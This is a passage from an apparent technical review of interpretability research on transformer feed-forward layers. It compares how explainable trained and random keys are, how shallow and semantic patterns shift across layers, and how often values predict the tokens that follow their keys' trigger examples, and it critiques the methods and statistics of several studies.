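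| Automatic explanation score | Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 0.790 | not available |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.782 | 0.817 |
| Original keys, only the ten largest coefficients at each token | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Original keys | 0.710 | 0.751 |
| Randomly initialised network | 0.679 | 0.656 |

The trained keys score higher than the random network by less than half a text out of 14 in Gemma and by about one and a third texts in Llama. They are 30% of the way from the random network's score to the sparse autoencoder's in Gemma, and 59% in Llama. Ye and colleagues report margins of two standard errors, around ±0.25 for each of these scores, which are much larger than any of the gaps. The order is the same in both models, but the Gemma result alone would be weak evidence that training makes keys easier to explain.

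The third row is more favorable to the keys. Ye and colleagues kept the ten largest coefficients at each token and set the rest to zero, and the keys scored close to the sparse autoencoders. This fits Shabalin and Piotrowski's 2026 comparison, in which neurons also did best against learned features on their strongest activations.

The ten largest coefficients, though, reproduce only 16% of the variation in the layer's output in Gemma and 24% in Llama, while the sparse autoencoders reproduce 70% and 59%. So the easily explained part of the keys' behaviour is a small part of what the layer does. There is also no control in which a random network keeps only its ten largest coefficients per token. The random network in the table must keep all its coefficients, because it reproduces its own output perfectly, which it could not do with ten per token. A key that is active on few texts may be easier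 to score whatever it responds to, so restricting the random network in the same way might have raised its score too.

Two of the other SAEBench measures are informative because they include the random network. *Sparse probing* trains a classifier on a few features to detect a property of a text, such as its sentiment, and reports its accuracy. The original keys scored 0.827 in Gemma and 0.876 in Llama, the sparse autoencoders scored 0.846 and 0.879, and the random networks scored 0.798 and 0.837. Even a few coefficients from an untrained network give a fairly good classifier, so we can learn little about training from this measure.

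*Absorption* measures how far a simple concept, such as words that start with S, is split across several features. Lower is better. Ye and colleagues count the original keys' score of 0.000 in both models as an advantage over the sparse autoencoders, which scored 0.087 and 0.097. But the random networks scored nearly as low, at 0.007 and 0.002, so a low score doesn't show that training has divided concepts well among the keys. On the remaining measures, most of which involve changing activations and observing the effects, the original keys did no better overall than the sparse autoencoders.

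### What a random network shows

A network with random weights can have explainable features because its input is still ordinary text. Each word gets a random vector, but always the same one, and random layers usually leave the vectors for two occurrences of "press" more alike than those for "press" and "harbour". So the top prefixes of a random key, like those of the random directions discussed earlier, may well end in the same word.

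Autoencoders can pick up the same structure. Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) trained them on the activations of randomly initialised transformers and found meaningful-looking features, a result that Ye and colleagues cite. Ye and colleagues' own control scores the random network's coefficients directly, without an autoencoder. Together the two controls show that a good explanation score can come from regularities in the text and in the way a transformer passes words along, whether or not the network has learned anything.

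Ye and colleagues refer to randomly initialised language models in one place and randomly initialised feed-forward layers in another, so it is unclear which parts of the network were random. If only the feed-forward layers were random, the keys received vectors from trained embeddings and attention, which already place related words and topics close together. Random keys could then respond to topics as well as to words, which would make the control stricter.

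The patterns are real despite both controls. If a random key's top prefixes all end with "press", the key does respond to "press", and the shared-pattern claim is true of it. But because of the control, we can no longer assume that training gave a key its pattern because the model needed it. The original study's account of keys as memories that store patterns from the training examples depends on that assumption.

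An average score over many features does not show whether trained keys differ from random keys in what they respond to, for example by responding to topics while random keys respond mostly to words. It also leaves out the value vectors, so it cannot show whether a key and its value belong together. The controls used only automatic scores, and neither Geva and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues had people read the top texts of a random network, so we still don't know how many patterns a person would find there under the original instructions.

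### The human check

Ye and colleagues had a person read the top texts of trained keys. They drew 50 features at random from each of four sources in layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B and printed ten top texts for each feature, taken from 200 million tokens of web pages. One author, who did not know which source each feature came from, sorted the 200 features as *superficial* if they responded to a surface pattern such as a particular word, *conceptual* if they responded to something broader such as a topic, and *uninterpretable* if they had no clear pattern.

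| Source of the 50 features | Superficial | Conceptual | Uninterpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original keys | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Original keys, ten largest coefficients only | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 |

Among the original keys, one superficial feature responded to the word "now" and one conceptual feature responded to things related to the coast. The results support Ye and colleagues' conclusion that the keys and the sparse autoencoder features are about equally interpretable, but the annotator found no clear pattern in about 70% of either. With samples of 50, the true share of uninterpretable keys in this layer could be from about 58% to 83%, so the check could also have missed a moderate difference between the two sources.

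Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) also found a low figure for sparse autoencoders. In *From Directions to Regions*, they report that on average 75% of the autoencoder features active on an input were not directly interpretable from its context. Their measure is slightly different because it gives more weight to frequently active features than a random draw does, but the result suggests that Ye and colleagues' annotator was not unusually strict.

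The labels for the original keys were not fully blind. In a further task, the annotator guessed the source of each feature from its ten texts and was right for 86% of the original keys, compared with 25% expected from guessing at random among four sources. Accuracy for the other three sources was between 13% and 28%. The annotator recognised the original keys by their activation values, which tend to be small and to vary a lot. An annotator who expected ordinary neurons to be messy could therefore have judged them more harshly. Any such bias can't have been very large if the autoencoder features, which the annotator did not recognise, did just as badly.

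Ye and colleagues also sorted keys by how closely their value vectors matched those of transcoder features, then labelled keys from the sorted groups. They found a recognisable pattern in 23 of 50 keys with a close match, but in only 9 of 50 with no match. About 6% of the layer's keys had a close match and 41% had none. The interpretable keys therefore seem to overlap partly with the features that a separately trained network learns, which is some evidence that their patterns are more than an annotator's impression.

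### Why every key had a pattern in one study and most had none in the other

Geva and colleagues' annotators found a pattern in each of 160 keys, while Ye and colleagues' annotator found one in 14 of 50. The studies differ in nearly everything that could affect these counts.

| | Original study (2020) | Gemma check (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | 160, ten from each of 16 layers | 50 from one middle layer |
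| Model | 247 million weights, ReLU | about 2 billion weights, gated |
| Corpus | Wikipedia, the model's own training text | Web pages |
| Material per key | 25 prefixes of single sentences | 10 longer passages with activations |
| Task | List every pattern in at least 3 prefixes | Choose superficial, conceptual or uninterpretable |
| Annotators | Graduate students, one per key | One author for all keys |

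The task is probably the biggest reason for the difference. For example, an invented key might have 25 prefixes, of which 6 end with "press", 5 are about naval battles, 5 contain clock times, 4 express a "part of" relation, and 5 have nothing in common with the rest. Under the original instructions, this key has four patterns, slightly above the average of 3.6, and 80% coverage, the top of the reported range, so it would count as a good result.

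An annotator might see ten of these 25 texts, drawn at random, and have to say whether the key has a clear pattern. On average, the ten would include two or three texts that end with "press", two about naval battles, two with clock times, one or two with the "part of" relation and two others. The chance that any one group makes up at least half of the ten is about 3%. Nearly every annotator would call this key uninterpretable. Both descriptions would be correct, because the first study counted small repetitions and the second looked for one thing the texts have in common.

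Key 895, with 21 of its 25 prefixes ending in "press", would pass either test. Without the pattern sizes, we can't tell how many of the 160 keys are like it and how many are like the invented key. But an average of 3.6 patterns per key fits a sample with many mixed keys, and superposition predicts mixed keys.

The difference in design between the models probably matters less. Ye and colleagues also scored the original keys of seven sizes of Pythia, a family of models with ungated feed-forward layers. The automatic scores were between 0.69 and 0.73, close to Gemma's 0.71, so gating does not seem to make keys much harder to explain, at least by this measure. The scores declined slightly as the Pythia models got larger. Bills and colleagues also found larger models harder to explain, with a much steeper trend. Part of the difference between the 2020 model and Gemma could therefore come from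 size.

The corpus probably also helped the original study. Wikipedia articles follow fixed formulas for things like sports seasons, military units and television episodes, so it is easier to find three similar sentences among 25 from Wikipedia than among 25 from a mixture of web pages. Using prefixes probably helped too, because a prefix stops at the token where the key is active, which makes a repeated last word obvious. In a long passage, the annotator has to find the active tokens first and then decide whether the cause is the word, the sentence or the subject of the whole page.

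The effect of the instructions is harder to determine. Shafran and colleagues had graduate students and GPT-5-mini label groups of 25 texts from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with the option of answering "no pattern", which both rarely chose. This is only weak evidence that readers of 25 texts will nearly always find something, as Geva and colleagues' annotators did, because the groups did not come from keys. Shafran and colleagues divided the space of hidden vectors into regions and grouped texts whose vectors were in the same region, so the vectors in a group were close to one another in many directions at once, whereas the vectors at the top of a key's list need to be alike only along the key's direction.

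## How patterns change from lower to upper layers

Annotators in the 2020 study by Geva and colleagues classed every pattern as shallow or semantic. Shallow patterns dominate in layers 1 to 9 of the model, where the prefixes on a key's list often end in the same word. Semantic patterns are more common in layers 10 to 16, where the prefixes on a list come from similar contexts without any obvious shared wording.

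### How firm the original finding is

The study labelled only ten keys per layer. If 60% of a layer's keys responded mainly to semantic patterns, a random sample of ten would include fewer than five such keys about one time in six. So the real boundary could easily be a layer or two away from layer 10.

The evidence for the direction of the change is much stronger. If depth made no difference, and each layer's ten keys were equally likely to be mostly shallow or mostly semantic, a single switch from shallow to semantic, at any layer, would occur about once in 4,400 repetitions of the study. The labels are a bigger concern than the sample, because only one reader labeled each key.

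The share of keys that are active on a typical prefix, which can be measured without annotators, falls towards layer 10, where semantic patterns overtake shallow ones. Geva and colleagues note the coincidence without explaining it. Perhaps keys at that depth are more selective, but counting active keys doesn't show which patterns they select for.

Geva and colleagues also note that their result agrees with earlier research on whole layers, which found surface features in lower layers and meaning in upper ones. Much of that research used probes, small classifiers trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a layer's vectors. In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) describe heavy criticism of the idea that BERT, an early Google language model, handles syntax first and semantics later. It was unclear whether the probes had found the property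 in the model or had learned it themselves.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of depth without using probes. In the early layers of five models, function words such as "the" and "was" tend to have vectors that point in directions where the other vectors in the text are short. Setting the vectors that showed this pattern most strongly in BERT's early layers to zero cut its accuracy at part-of-speech tagging from 91% to below 10%, but reduced its performance on semantic tasks only a little. Zeroing a different group of vectors in late layers had the reverse effect. This is decent evidence that depth matters in BERT, but it concerns the vectors that keys receive rather than the keys themselves. It also contrasts grammar with meaning, while the 2020 annotators contrasted repeated wording with shared topics.

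### Removing one token

Geva and colleagues also tested the shift without annotators. They sampled 100 random keys from each of the 16 layers and took the top 50 prefixes for each key. They then removed the first token, the last token or a random token from each prefix and measured the relative change in the key's memory coefficient.

Removing the first token from "Groening told the press", which is in the list for key 895, leaves "told the press", and removing the last leaves "Groening told the". If the key responds to the word "press", removing the last token should change its response far more. Removing the last token should have less effect on a key for television shows, because "From the original NBC daytime version, archived" is still plainly about television without "archived".

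In Geva and colleagues' plot, removing a token from a prefix changes a key's activation by roughly 10% to 70%. The end of a prefix matters more than the beginning, but removing the last token has less effect in upper layers than in lower ones. I find this more convincing than the human labels because the sample has ten times as many keys per layer and nobody had to decide what counts as a topic.

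Removing the last token gives the vector of the token before it, so the test measures how sharply a key's coefficient changes between neighbouring tokens. In the toy corpus, "The ship left port" had a coefficient of 2 and "The ship left" had a coefficient of 1, so removing "port" would halve the key's coefficient. The coefficient of a key that follows a topic should change slowly. But if the vectors of neighbouring tokens grow more alike towards the top of the model, the coefficient for a random direction would change slowly too. Geva and colleagues did not run the test on random directions, so a slow change does not prove that a key follows a topic.

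The percentages also depend on each key's bias, which acts as a threshold. Suppose removing a token lowers the inner product of a prefix and a key from 10 to 9. The coefficient falls by 10% if the key has no bias, but by 50%, from 2 to 1, if the bias is −8. If biases differ between layers, they could explain part of the trend.

Even a small change after removing the last token shows only that a key depends on more than that token. It could depend on the topic, a long fixed phrase or the length of the prefix. Conversely, the annotator classed the time-range key in layer 13 as semantic, yet removing "until" from "Weekend tolls are in effect from 7:00 pm Friday until" would probably lower the key's coefficient a lot. Random deletions give a rough baseline for how much any damage to a prefix lowers the coefficient, but in a five-token prefix one in five of them removes the last token.

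### Keywords and concepts in code models

In the closest repetition of the original protocol, Haider, Farooq and colleagues (2024, *Looking into Black Box Code Language Models*) studied two models that write code, Codegen-Mono and Polycoder. Each has 2.7 billion weights and 32 layers with 10,240 keys per layer, or 327,680 keys in total. They used a corpus of 5,000 files each of Python, Go and Java from public GitHub repositories and automatically collected the top 50 prefixes for every key.

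Nobody can read 327,680 such lists, so Haider and colleagues chose keys in four steps.

1. They picked a library or programming concept, such as NumPy, a Python library for numerical work.
2. A regular expression (a search pattern for text) found the keys with at least one matching prefix among their top 50. For NumPy, 114,020 keys remained.
3. They sorted these keys into five ranges by how many of the 50 prefixes matched.
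4. They drew five random keys from each range in each layer and read their lists.

Some ranges held too few keys, so this gave 15 to 25 keys per layer for each library, or 480 to 800 for a whole model. The next table lists 24 keys they print as examples, with the layer in brackets.

| Model and language | Layers 1–8 | Layers 11–22 | Layers 26–32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codegen-Mono, Python | "frame" (1), "assert" (7) | array slicing (11), mathematics (14) | images (26), loss (32) |
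| Polycoder, Python | "add" (1), "randn" (8) | loading and saving (15), datasets (22) | training labels (26), array declarations (31) |
| Polycoder, Go | "runtime" (1), "func" (8) | the string "time.Duration" (15), flag values (22) | internet checks and errors (26), comments (30) |
| Polycoder, Java | "has" (1), errors and exceptions (8) | time (15), network protocols (21) | logs and errors (26), loops (31) |

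Seven of the eight keys from layers 1 to 8 respond to a keyword or a piece of one, while 15 of the 16 keys from layer 11 upwards are labelled with a concept. The mathematics key responds to calls of mathematical functions and also to a comment that contains an equation. The loss key (a loss is the number that training tries to reduce) responds to a line that weights a loss and to another that starts computing gradients. Haider and colleagues also mention an image-related key, not among the printed examples, that responded to an array of 0 and 255, the limits of ordinary pixel values.

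In layer 8 of Polycoder, one Java key responds to errors and exceptions, while the other keys shown at that depth respond to single keywords. The prefixes that activate the error key log an error, print a syntax error and make a test fail, each with different wording. Haider and colleagues conclude that the boundary where semantic patterns begin is not very clear.

The selection limits what we can learn from this. Haider and colleagues read only keys that had something to do with a chosen library or concept, and then chose which of them to print. They do not report how many keys in each layer they classed as keywords or concepts, so there is no curve to compare with the 2020 one. (They also switched off keys to see which predictions suffered, but that tests whether the model uses the keys.)

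The filter is also weak. If 1% of the lines in a corpus matched the NumPy expression, 39% of random lists of 50 lines would contain a match, and the 114,020 keys that passed the filter are 35% of the total. The printed expression is "np.", and an unescaped dot in a regular expression matches any character. If it was run as printed, it would also match the word "input". Sorting the keys into ranges partly fixes this, since a key would not get 40 matching prefixes out of 50 by chance.

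Haider and colleagues argue that their upper-layer keys must capture concepts because the prefixes rarely repeat keywords. But several of the printed examples do repeat them. All three prefixes for "logs and errors" in layer 26 contain "String.format(", and all three for "array declarations" in layer 31 contain "dtype=". The comments in layer 30 all start with a comment mark. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that the slicing key may respond only to the colon. A reader who didn't know the layers might well call some of these keys shallow.

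Their examples of polysemantic keys have the opposite problem. They present three keys, from layers 18, 29 and 30 of Codegen-Mono, as having prefixes with no shared theme. But the layer 18 key's prefixes all turn data into arrays, two of them with a stated number format, which looks like a theme. Both sets of examples suggest that the shallow and semantic labels depend a good deal on the reader.

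### Dead keys and token detectors in OPT

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) avoids this difficulty by counting activations in Meta's OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion weights. OPT uses ReLU, so the original formula applies unchanged and a key is active exactly when its coefficient is above zero.

They first looked for "dead" keys, which never became active on over 20 million tokens of encyclopaedia articles, code, mathematics, legal texts and other material. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the keys were dead. Almost all the dead keys were in the first half of the network. Larger models had more dead keys, and their other keys were active less often.

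A dead key may respond only to something very rare. If a key is inactive on 20 million tokens and we treat them as independent draws, we can say with 95% confidence that it is active on fewer than about one token in seven million. The original search would still return 25 prefixes for such a key.

Voita and colleagues then looked for keys that detect particular tokens, using over 5 million tokens of text. A key counts as a token detector if it passes these checks:

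- one to five tokens account for at least 95% of its activations;
- the key is active at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens occurs;
- the tokens that meet the previous condition together still account for at least 95% of its activations.

This criterion is far stricter than finding three similar prefixes among 25, because the key must be active on its tokens and almost nothing else, whatever text comes before them. Most detectors cover several forms of one word. For example, one in layer 5 of the largest model responds to "weather" with and without a capital letter, and one in layer 10 responds to "school", "schools" and "schooling".

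The largest model has 5,351 token detectors, a small share of its keys, since a single layer has over 35,000. No layer has detectors for more than about 1,500 different tokens, but together the layers cover over 10,000, because each layer mostly detects tokens that the layers below it do not. In models with fewer than 13 billion weights, the number of detectors first rises with depth and then falls. Larger models have many even in the first layer. Detectors for pairs and triples of tokens show similar trends, with an even wider gap between small and large models.

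Voita and colleagues explain the difference between the lower and upper halves by the number of things a layer has to represent. There are only so many common words and phrases, so a wide enough layer can reserve keys for some of them, but there are far more shades of meaning than any layer has keys. This explanation fits the 2020 result for lower layers and predicts that upper layers have more mixed keys.

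This is harder to reconcile with *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, which found that early layers spread features over combinations of keys, while middle layers have dedicated keys. Both results can hold if lower layers reserve a few keys for common words and spread other features over combinations. The OPT numbers are consistent with this, because token detectors are a small minority of keys.

The counts confirm only the lower-layer part of the shift. Voita and colleagues looked for token detectors in the first half of each network and relied on earlier studies, including the 2020 one, for the view that upper layers deal with meaning. The 350-million-weight model, close in size to the 2020 model, has no dead keys and no comparable concentration on a few tokens. It normalises vectors after each attention and feed-forward part, while the other OPT models do so before, so design details can evidently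 change a layer's keys.

OPT also has keys that respond to a token's position in the text, regardless of content. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such keys are active on regularly spaced ranges of positions and together cover every position. In the 2020 protocol, the list for such a key would contain prefixes of similar length on unrelated subjects. An annotator looking for words and topics would probably miss the similar length, and neither "shallow" nor "semantic" describes this pattern well.

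### Languages, speech and sentence structure

If keys at a given depth have typical roles, models trained from different random weights should develop similar keys at similar depths. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting point. Using activations on 100 million tokens, they matched each key in one version to the key in each other version whose activations correlated with it most. Close matches were rare. In the medium-sized model, only 1,253 of 98,304 keys matched their counterparts much better than they matched random mixtures of keys. But the best match tended to be at a similar depth, so the roles of layers seem to depend on more than the randomness of one training run.

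The roles of different layers depend on the property we look at. In *Unveiling Multilinguality in Transformer Models*, Bhattacharya and Bojar (2023) fed Czech sentences and their English translations, prefix by prefix, to XGLM, a model trained on 30 languages. For each prefix and layer, they recorded the ten keys with the largest coefficients. Keys that appeared only for Czech were common near the input and the output and rarer in layers 8 to 15 of 24. They also tested how well a single key's coefficient can distinguish Czech from English. Keys that do this well are most common near the input, and their number rises again in the last few layers.

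We would expect this if the middle layers work on meaning, since a sentence and its translation mean the same thing. But the evidence is weak. The number of English-only keys showed no such dip, and the model had seen about 93 times as much English as Czech in training. Also, nobody read the prefixes, so we don't know whether the shared keys in the middle layers respond to topics or to something else the two texts have in common, such as names and numbers.

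Speech models show a similar curve. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024, *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*) noted which keys of MelHuBERT, a model of recorded speech, were often among the most active 1% for each phone (individual speech sound). They then checked whether these sets of keys grouped by type of sound, by the speaker's gender and by pitch. The sets grouped clearly by type of sound in every layer, most clearly in layer 8. They grouped tightly by gender and pitch only in the first two layers and the last one.

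Gender and pitch are properties of the recorded voice, whereas a phone is a category that different voices share. So patterns in the lower layers go from surface features to abstract ones here too, and surface features return in the final layers. The analogy with text is loose, though, because a text model's input has nothing like a voice.

The most recent counts per layer make the trend across layers less clear. *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* (An, Song and colleagues, 2025) searched six models for keys that follow sentence structure. The study joined many four-unit sentences, each made of two two-unit phrases, into one continuous text (a unit is a word in English and a syllable in Chinese). The coefficient of a key that follows sentences should then repeat every four units, and the coefficient of a key that follows phrases should repeat every two. The study measured both with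 a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its regular rhythms, and kept only keys whose rhythm was much stronger than in a version of the text with the word order scrambled.

On the Chinese text, these keys were most common in the early layers of Google's Gemma models, the middle layers of GPT-2, and the later layers of Llama and Zhipu's GLM-4. Their highest share in any layer was 27% in Gemma, 11% in Llama 2, and 4.5% in Llama 3.1. So a claim like "syntax comes early" may hold for one family of models but not another, and we can infer little about where to look in a current model from a boundary at layer 10 of 16 in one small model.

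An and colleagues also found that sentence keys and phrase keys are common in the same layers, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.99. If models handled small units in lower layers and large units in upper layers, phrase keys should peak in lower layers than sentence keys. But the method may produce some of this overlap. I calculated the strength of each rhythm for three invented keys from their coefficients over one sentence, and the next table gives the results.

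| Coefficients over four units, repeated in each sentence | Sentence rhythm | Phrase rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |

The key in the last row is active only on the first unit of each sentence, never on the second phrase, yet it has both rhythms in equal strength. Keys that mark the start of a sentence would tend to be counted under both rhythms, so the two counts would rise and fall together.

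### Two kinds of pattern or a scale

Geva and colleagues define "shallow" and "semantic" by example, which leaves many cases in between unclear. The key in layer 6 for military prefixes ending with "base" or "bases" is labeled both shallow and semantic. One of the OPT detectors in layer 10 responds to "he", "him" and "himself", in upper and lower case. By the OPT test it is a pure token detector, but its tokens are related more by grammar and meaning than by spelling.

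It may be clearer to ask separately how much of the prefix a key depends on and how much the wording that activates it can vary. These two properties do not always go together, as in the following table, where the fixed phrase is an invented example.

| | Fixed wording | Varied wording |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on the last token | "substitutes" | "he", "him", "himself" |
| Depends on much of the prefix | "for the first time since the" | television shows |

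The 2020 annotators mainly judged the wording, while the token-removal test measures how much the coefficient depends on the end of the prefix. Because the two methods measure different things, their agreement is stronger evidence than repeating either one would be. They could still disagree about a particular key, and Geva and colleagues don't report whether the keys with semantic labels were the ones that kept their coefficients when the last token was removed, though the 160 labelled keys would have been enough to check this.

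Both questions have answers on a scale. Voita and colleagues count how many different tokens account for 95% of a key's activations, which may be one, five or thousands. The drop in a key's coefficient after a deletion can also take any value. Plotting these numbers for each layer would show whether keys form two clusters or spread out evenly. Until someone does this for a range of models, "shallow" and "semantic" are best read as the two ends of a scale. On that reading, keys tend to lie closer to the semantic end in upper layers, and an error-handling key in layer 8 is not much of an exception.

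### Whether the last layers return to tokens

The speech and translation results suggest that surface properties return near the output. We would expect this in a language model, because the last layer has to produce a probability for each particular token, in a particular language. Gurnee and colleagues found a large family of keys in the late layers of GPT-2 whose values clearly raise or lower the probability of a coherent set of tokens, such as second-person pronouns or single-digit numbers. Keys that lower probabilities are typically in later layers than keys that raise them.

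These keys affect the output at the token level, but their trigger examples need not share a token-level pattern. For example, a key that raises the probability of "you" and "your" could be active after many kinds of sentence with no wording in common. In their 2020 study, Geva and colleagues do not describe a return to shallow patterns in the last layers, and their example from layer 16 is the key for television shows. Among the keys printed for the code models, those for loops and loss come from layers 31 and 32.

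The original protocol could have missed a return to token-level patterns in the upper layers. Geva and colleagues found that from layer 10 onwards, the token that the residual stream ranks highest quickly comes to match the model's final prediction, so the vectors in upper layers increasingly encode the next word. A key there might respond to prefixes that share a likely next word, such as "The ship took", "She plays a small" and "for the most", which could all continue with "part". The annotators read the prefixes without the next word, so these three would have looked unrelated, and the annotators could have left them unlabeled or given them a vague topic. Printing the next word beside each prefix would have shown whether some upper-layer keys have a token-level pattern in the next word.

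### The studies side by side

| Study | Model | Keys examined | Method | Result by depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues, labels | 16-layer Wikipedia model | 160, ten per layer | People label the 25 top prefixes | Shallow patterns dominate layers 1–9, semantic ones are more common in 10–16 |
| Geva and colleagues, token removal | Same model | 1,600, 100 per layer | Remove one token from the 50 top prefixes | The last token matters less in upper layers |
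| Voita and colleagues | OPT, 125 million to 66 billion weights | All for dead keys, the lower half for token detectors | Count activations on 5 to 20 million tokens | Dead keys only in the first half, with more dead keys and token detectors in larger models |
| Bhattacharya and Bojar | XGLM, 1.7 billion weights | All, by their activity on each prefix | Compare Czech and English prefixes | More language-specific keys near input and output |
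| Gurnee and colleagues | GPT-2, five training runs | 98,304 in the medium model | Correlate activations across runs | Matching keys tend to lie at similar depths |
| Haider and colleagues | Codegen-Mono and Polycoder | 327,680 searched per model, 15–25 read per layer and library | Filter the 50 top prefixes, then read them | Keywords low, concepts higher, no counts per class |
| Lin and colleagues | MelHuBERT and other speech models | All | Match active keys with sounds, gender and pitch | In MelHuBERT, gender and pitch clearest in the first two layers and the last, sounds in layer 8 |
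| An and colleagues | GPT-2, Gemma, Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3.1, GLM-4 | All | Look for sentence and phrase rhythms in activations | Peaks early in Gemma, in the middle in GPT-2, late in Llama and GLM-4 |

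## How often a row agrees with its paired output row

The annotators in the 2020 study read each prefix without its next word. Geva and colleagues used that word in a separate test of the values. They conjectured that a value stores the distribution of tokens that follow its key's pattern. If so, the value paired with a key that responds to phrases like "owing in large" should favour "part". The test needs no annotators, so it can cover every key in the model.

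### From a value to a ranking of words

A language model turns its final vector into a prediction with the output embedding, E, which holds one learned vector per token. The inner product of the final vector with a token's vector is that token's score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A value has the same length d as the final vector, so the same step works on it. Geva and colleagues compute

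pᵢ = softmax(vᵢ · E)

and read the result as the prediction the model would make if the value were its final vector. The test then has four steps for each key.

1. Find the key's top trigger example.
2. Look up the token that follows this prefix in the corpus.
3. Rank the vocabulary by pᵢ and take the first token.
4. Count a match if the two tokens are the same.

The agreement rate of a layer is the share of its keys with a match.

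We can run the test on the toy layer and the two earlier sentences, "The ship left port" and "Rain fell". The output vectors below are invented.

| Token | Output vector | Score from v₁ = (0, 1, 2) | Score from v₂ = (5, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| port | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 5 |
| fell | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| left | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 5 |
| ship | (2, 0, 0) | 0 | 10 |
| The | (0, 1, −1) | −1 | 0 |
| Rain | (1, 0, −1) | −2 | 5 |

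The second key's top trigger example is "The", with a coefficient of 4. The next token is "ship", which v₂ ranks first, so this pair agrees. The first key's top trigger example is "Rain", followed by "fell". v₁ ranks "port" first and "fell" second, so this pair disagrees and the layer's agreement rate is 50%.

The probabilities themselves mean little because the layer multiplies each value by its memory coefficient before adding it. The softmax gives "port" a probability of 63% for v₁ and 95% for 3 · v₁. The ranking is the same in both cases, so the test uses only the ranking.

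The model's agreement rate is close to zero in layers 1 to 10, then rises quickly from layer 11 and reaches 3.5%, or about 143 of a layer's 4,096 pairs. A uniform guess over the vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens would match 0.0004% of the time, which gives an expected total of about a quarter of one match in the whole model. The next token's rank under the value also improves towards the top of the model, so upper-layer values come closer to predicting it even when their top-ranked token is different.

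### What 3.5% is worth

Even in the layer with the highest agreement, more than 96% of values do not predict the word that follows their key's pattern.

The test is very strict, though, because it accepts only the token that happened to follow one prefix, when many others could have. A trigger example for the time-range key in layer 13 ends "from 11:00 am to", and any of a dozen hours could come next. Suppose the most common continuation of a typical pattern follows it 20% of the time. A value that stored the distribution perfectly would pass the test one time in five, so a rate of 3.5% would mean that about one value in six was perfect. The 20% is only an illustration, but one could estimate the real ceiling by counting how often the same token follows several of a key's top prefixes.

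Geva and colleagues also tried a looser test. They took the 100 values that give the highest probability to their top-ranked token, 97 of which are in layers 11 to 16, and checked the top 50 prefixes for each value's paired key. For 46 of the 100 values, the top-ranked token follows at least one of those prefixes.

| Layer | Value's first token | Top 50 prefixes that this token follows |
|---|---|---|
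| 15 | part | 46 (92%) |
| 16 | line | 42 (84%) |
| 15 | each | 34 (68%) |
| 16 | played | 8 (16%) |
| 13 | extratropical | 2 (4%) |
| 12 | jail | 2 (4%) |

The 92% for "part" can't be an accident. The printed prefix for "jail" ends "sentenced to twenty days in", where "prison" would do just as well, and a value that favoured "jail" would fail on every prefix that continued that way. Even 4% can be a lot for a rare word. If "extratropical" made up one in 100,000 tokens, it would follow two or more of 50 random prefixes about once in eight million tries. (Two articles about storms that share a sentence would make this much more likely.)

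However, these 100 values were the most promising in the model, and 54 of them had no match in 50 attempts. A common word can also easily match at least once in 50 attempts by chance. If "the" follows 6% of prefixes, a value that ranks "the" first would get at least one match about 95% of the time, whatever its key responds to.

### A better measure of chance

The same problem affects the main comparison. A uniform guess gives "the" and "extratropical" the same probability, but some tokens follow prefixes far more often than others, and values probably rank some tokens first far more often too. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 5% of a layer's values rank "the" first and that "the" follows 6% of the top prefixes. Even if keys and values were unrelated, "the" alone would produce a match for 5% × 6% = 0.3% of the pairs, about 800 times the rate expected from a uniform guess.

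The agreement expected by chance is the share of values that rank a token first times the share of top prefixes that the token follows, summed over all tokens. To estimate it for a layer, one can randomly pair the layer's 4,096 keys with its 4,096 values, recompute the agreement rate, and average over many such shuffles. This takes very little computation because it requires only two lists of 4,096 tokens.

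Geva and colleagues compared their result only with a uniform guess, not with the rate after randomly re-pairing the rows. The near-zero rate in the lower layers can't replace that shuffled baseline, because the values there may rank quite different tokens first. Still, common words alone are unlikely to explain the 3.5% rate in the upper layers. That would require something like 35% of the values in a layer to rank "the" first while "the" followed 10% of the top prefixes. If the shuffled rate were 0.3%, chance would rarely move it by more than 0.2 points in a layer of this size. The upper layers probably agree more often than chance predicts, but by a factor of perhaps ten, not the factor of nine thousand that the uniform guess suggests.

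### Lower layers and sets of related words

Geva and colleagues suggest that lower layers fail because their vectors are not in the same embedding space as the output. The model applies E only to the final vector, so the vectors of layer 3 may use different directions for the same words. If they do, ranking the vocabulary with E gives nonsense for a value from that layer, even if the layers above can use it.

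A follow-up, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022), made this explanation less convincing. Graduate students examined the 30 highest-ranked tokens of each sampled value instead of only the first. The sample was ten random values per layer, 160 from the 16-layer Wikipedia model and 120 from a 12-layer GPT-2. The students looked for concepts shared by at least four of the 30 tokens and classed them as semantic, syntactic or, in the Wikipedia model, names.

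The results included sets of words such as "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi" and "which, whose, Which, whom, where, who, wherein". This time the experiment included a control of ten random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones.

| Share of top tokens that fit a concept | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 55.1% | 37% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |

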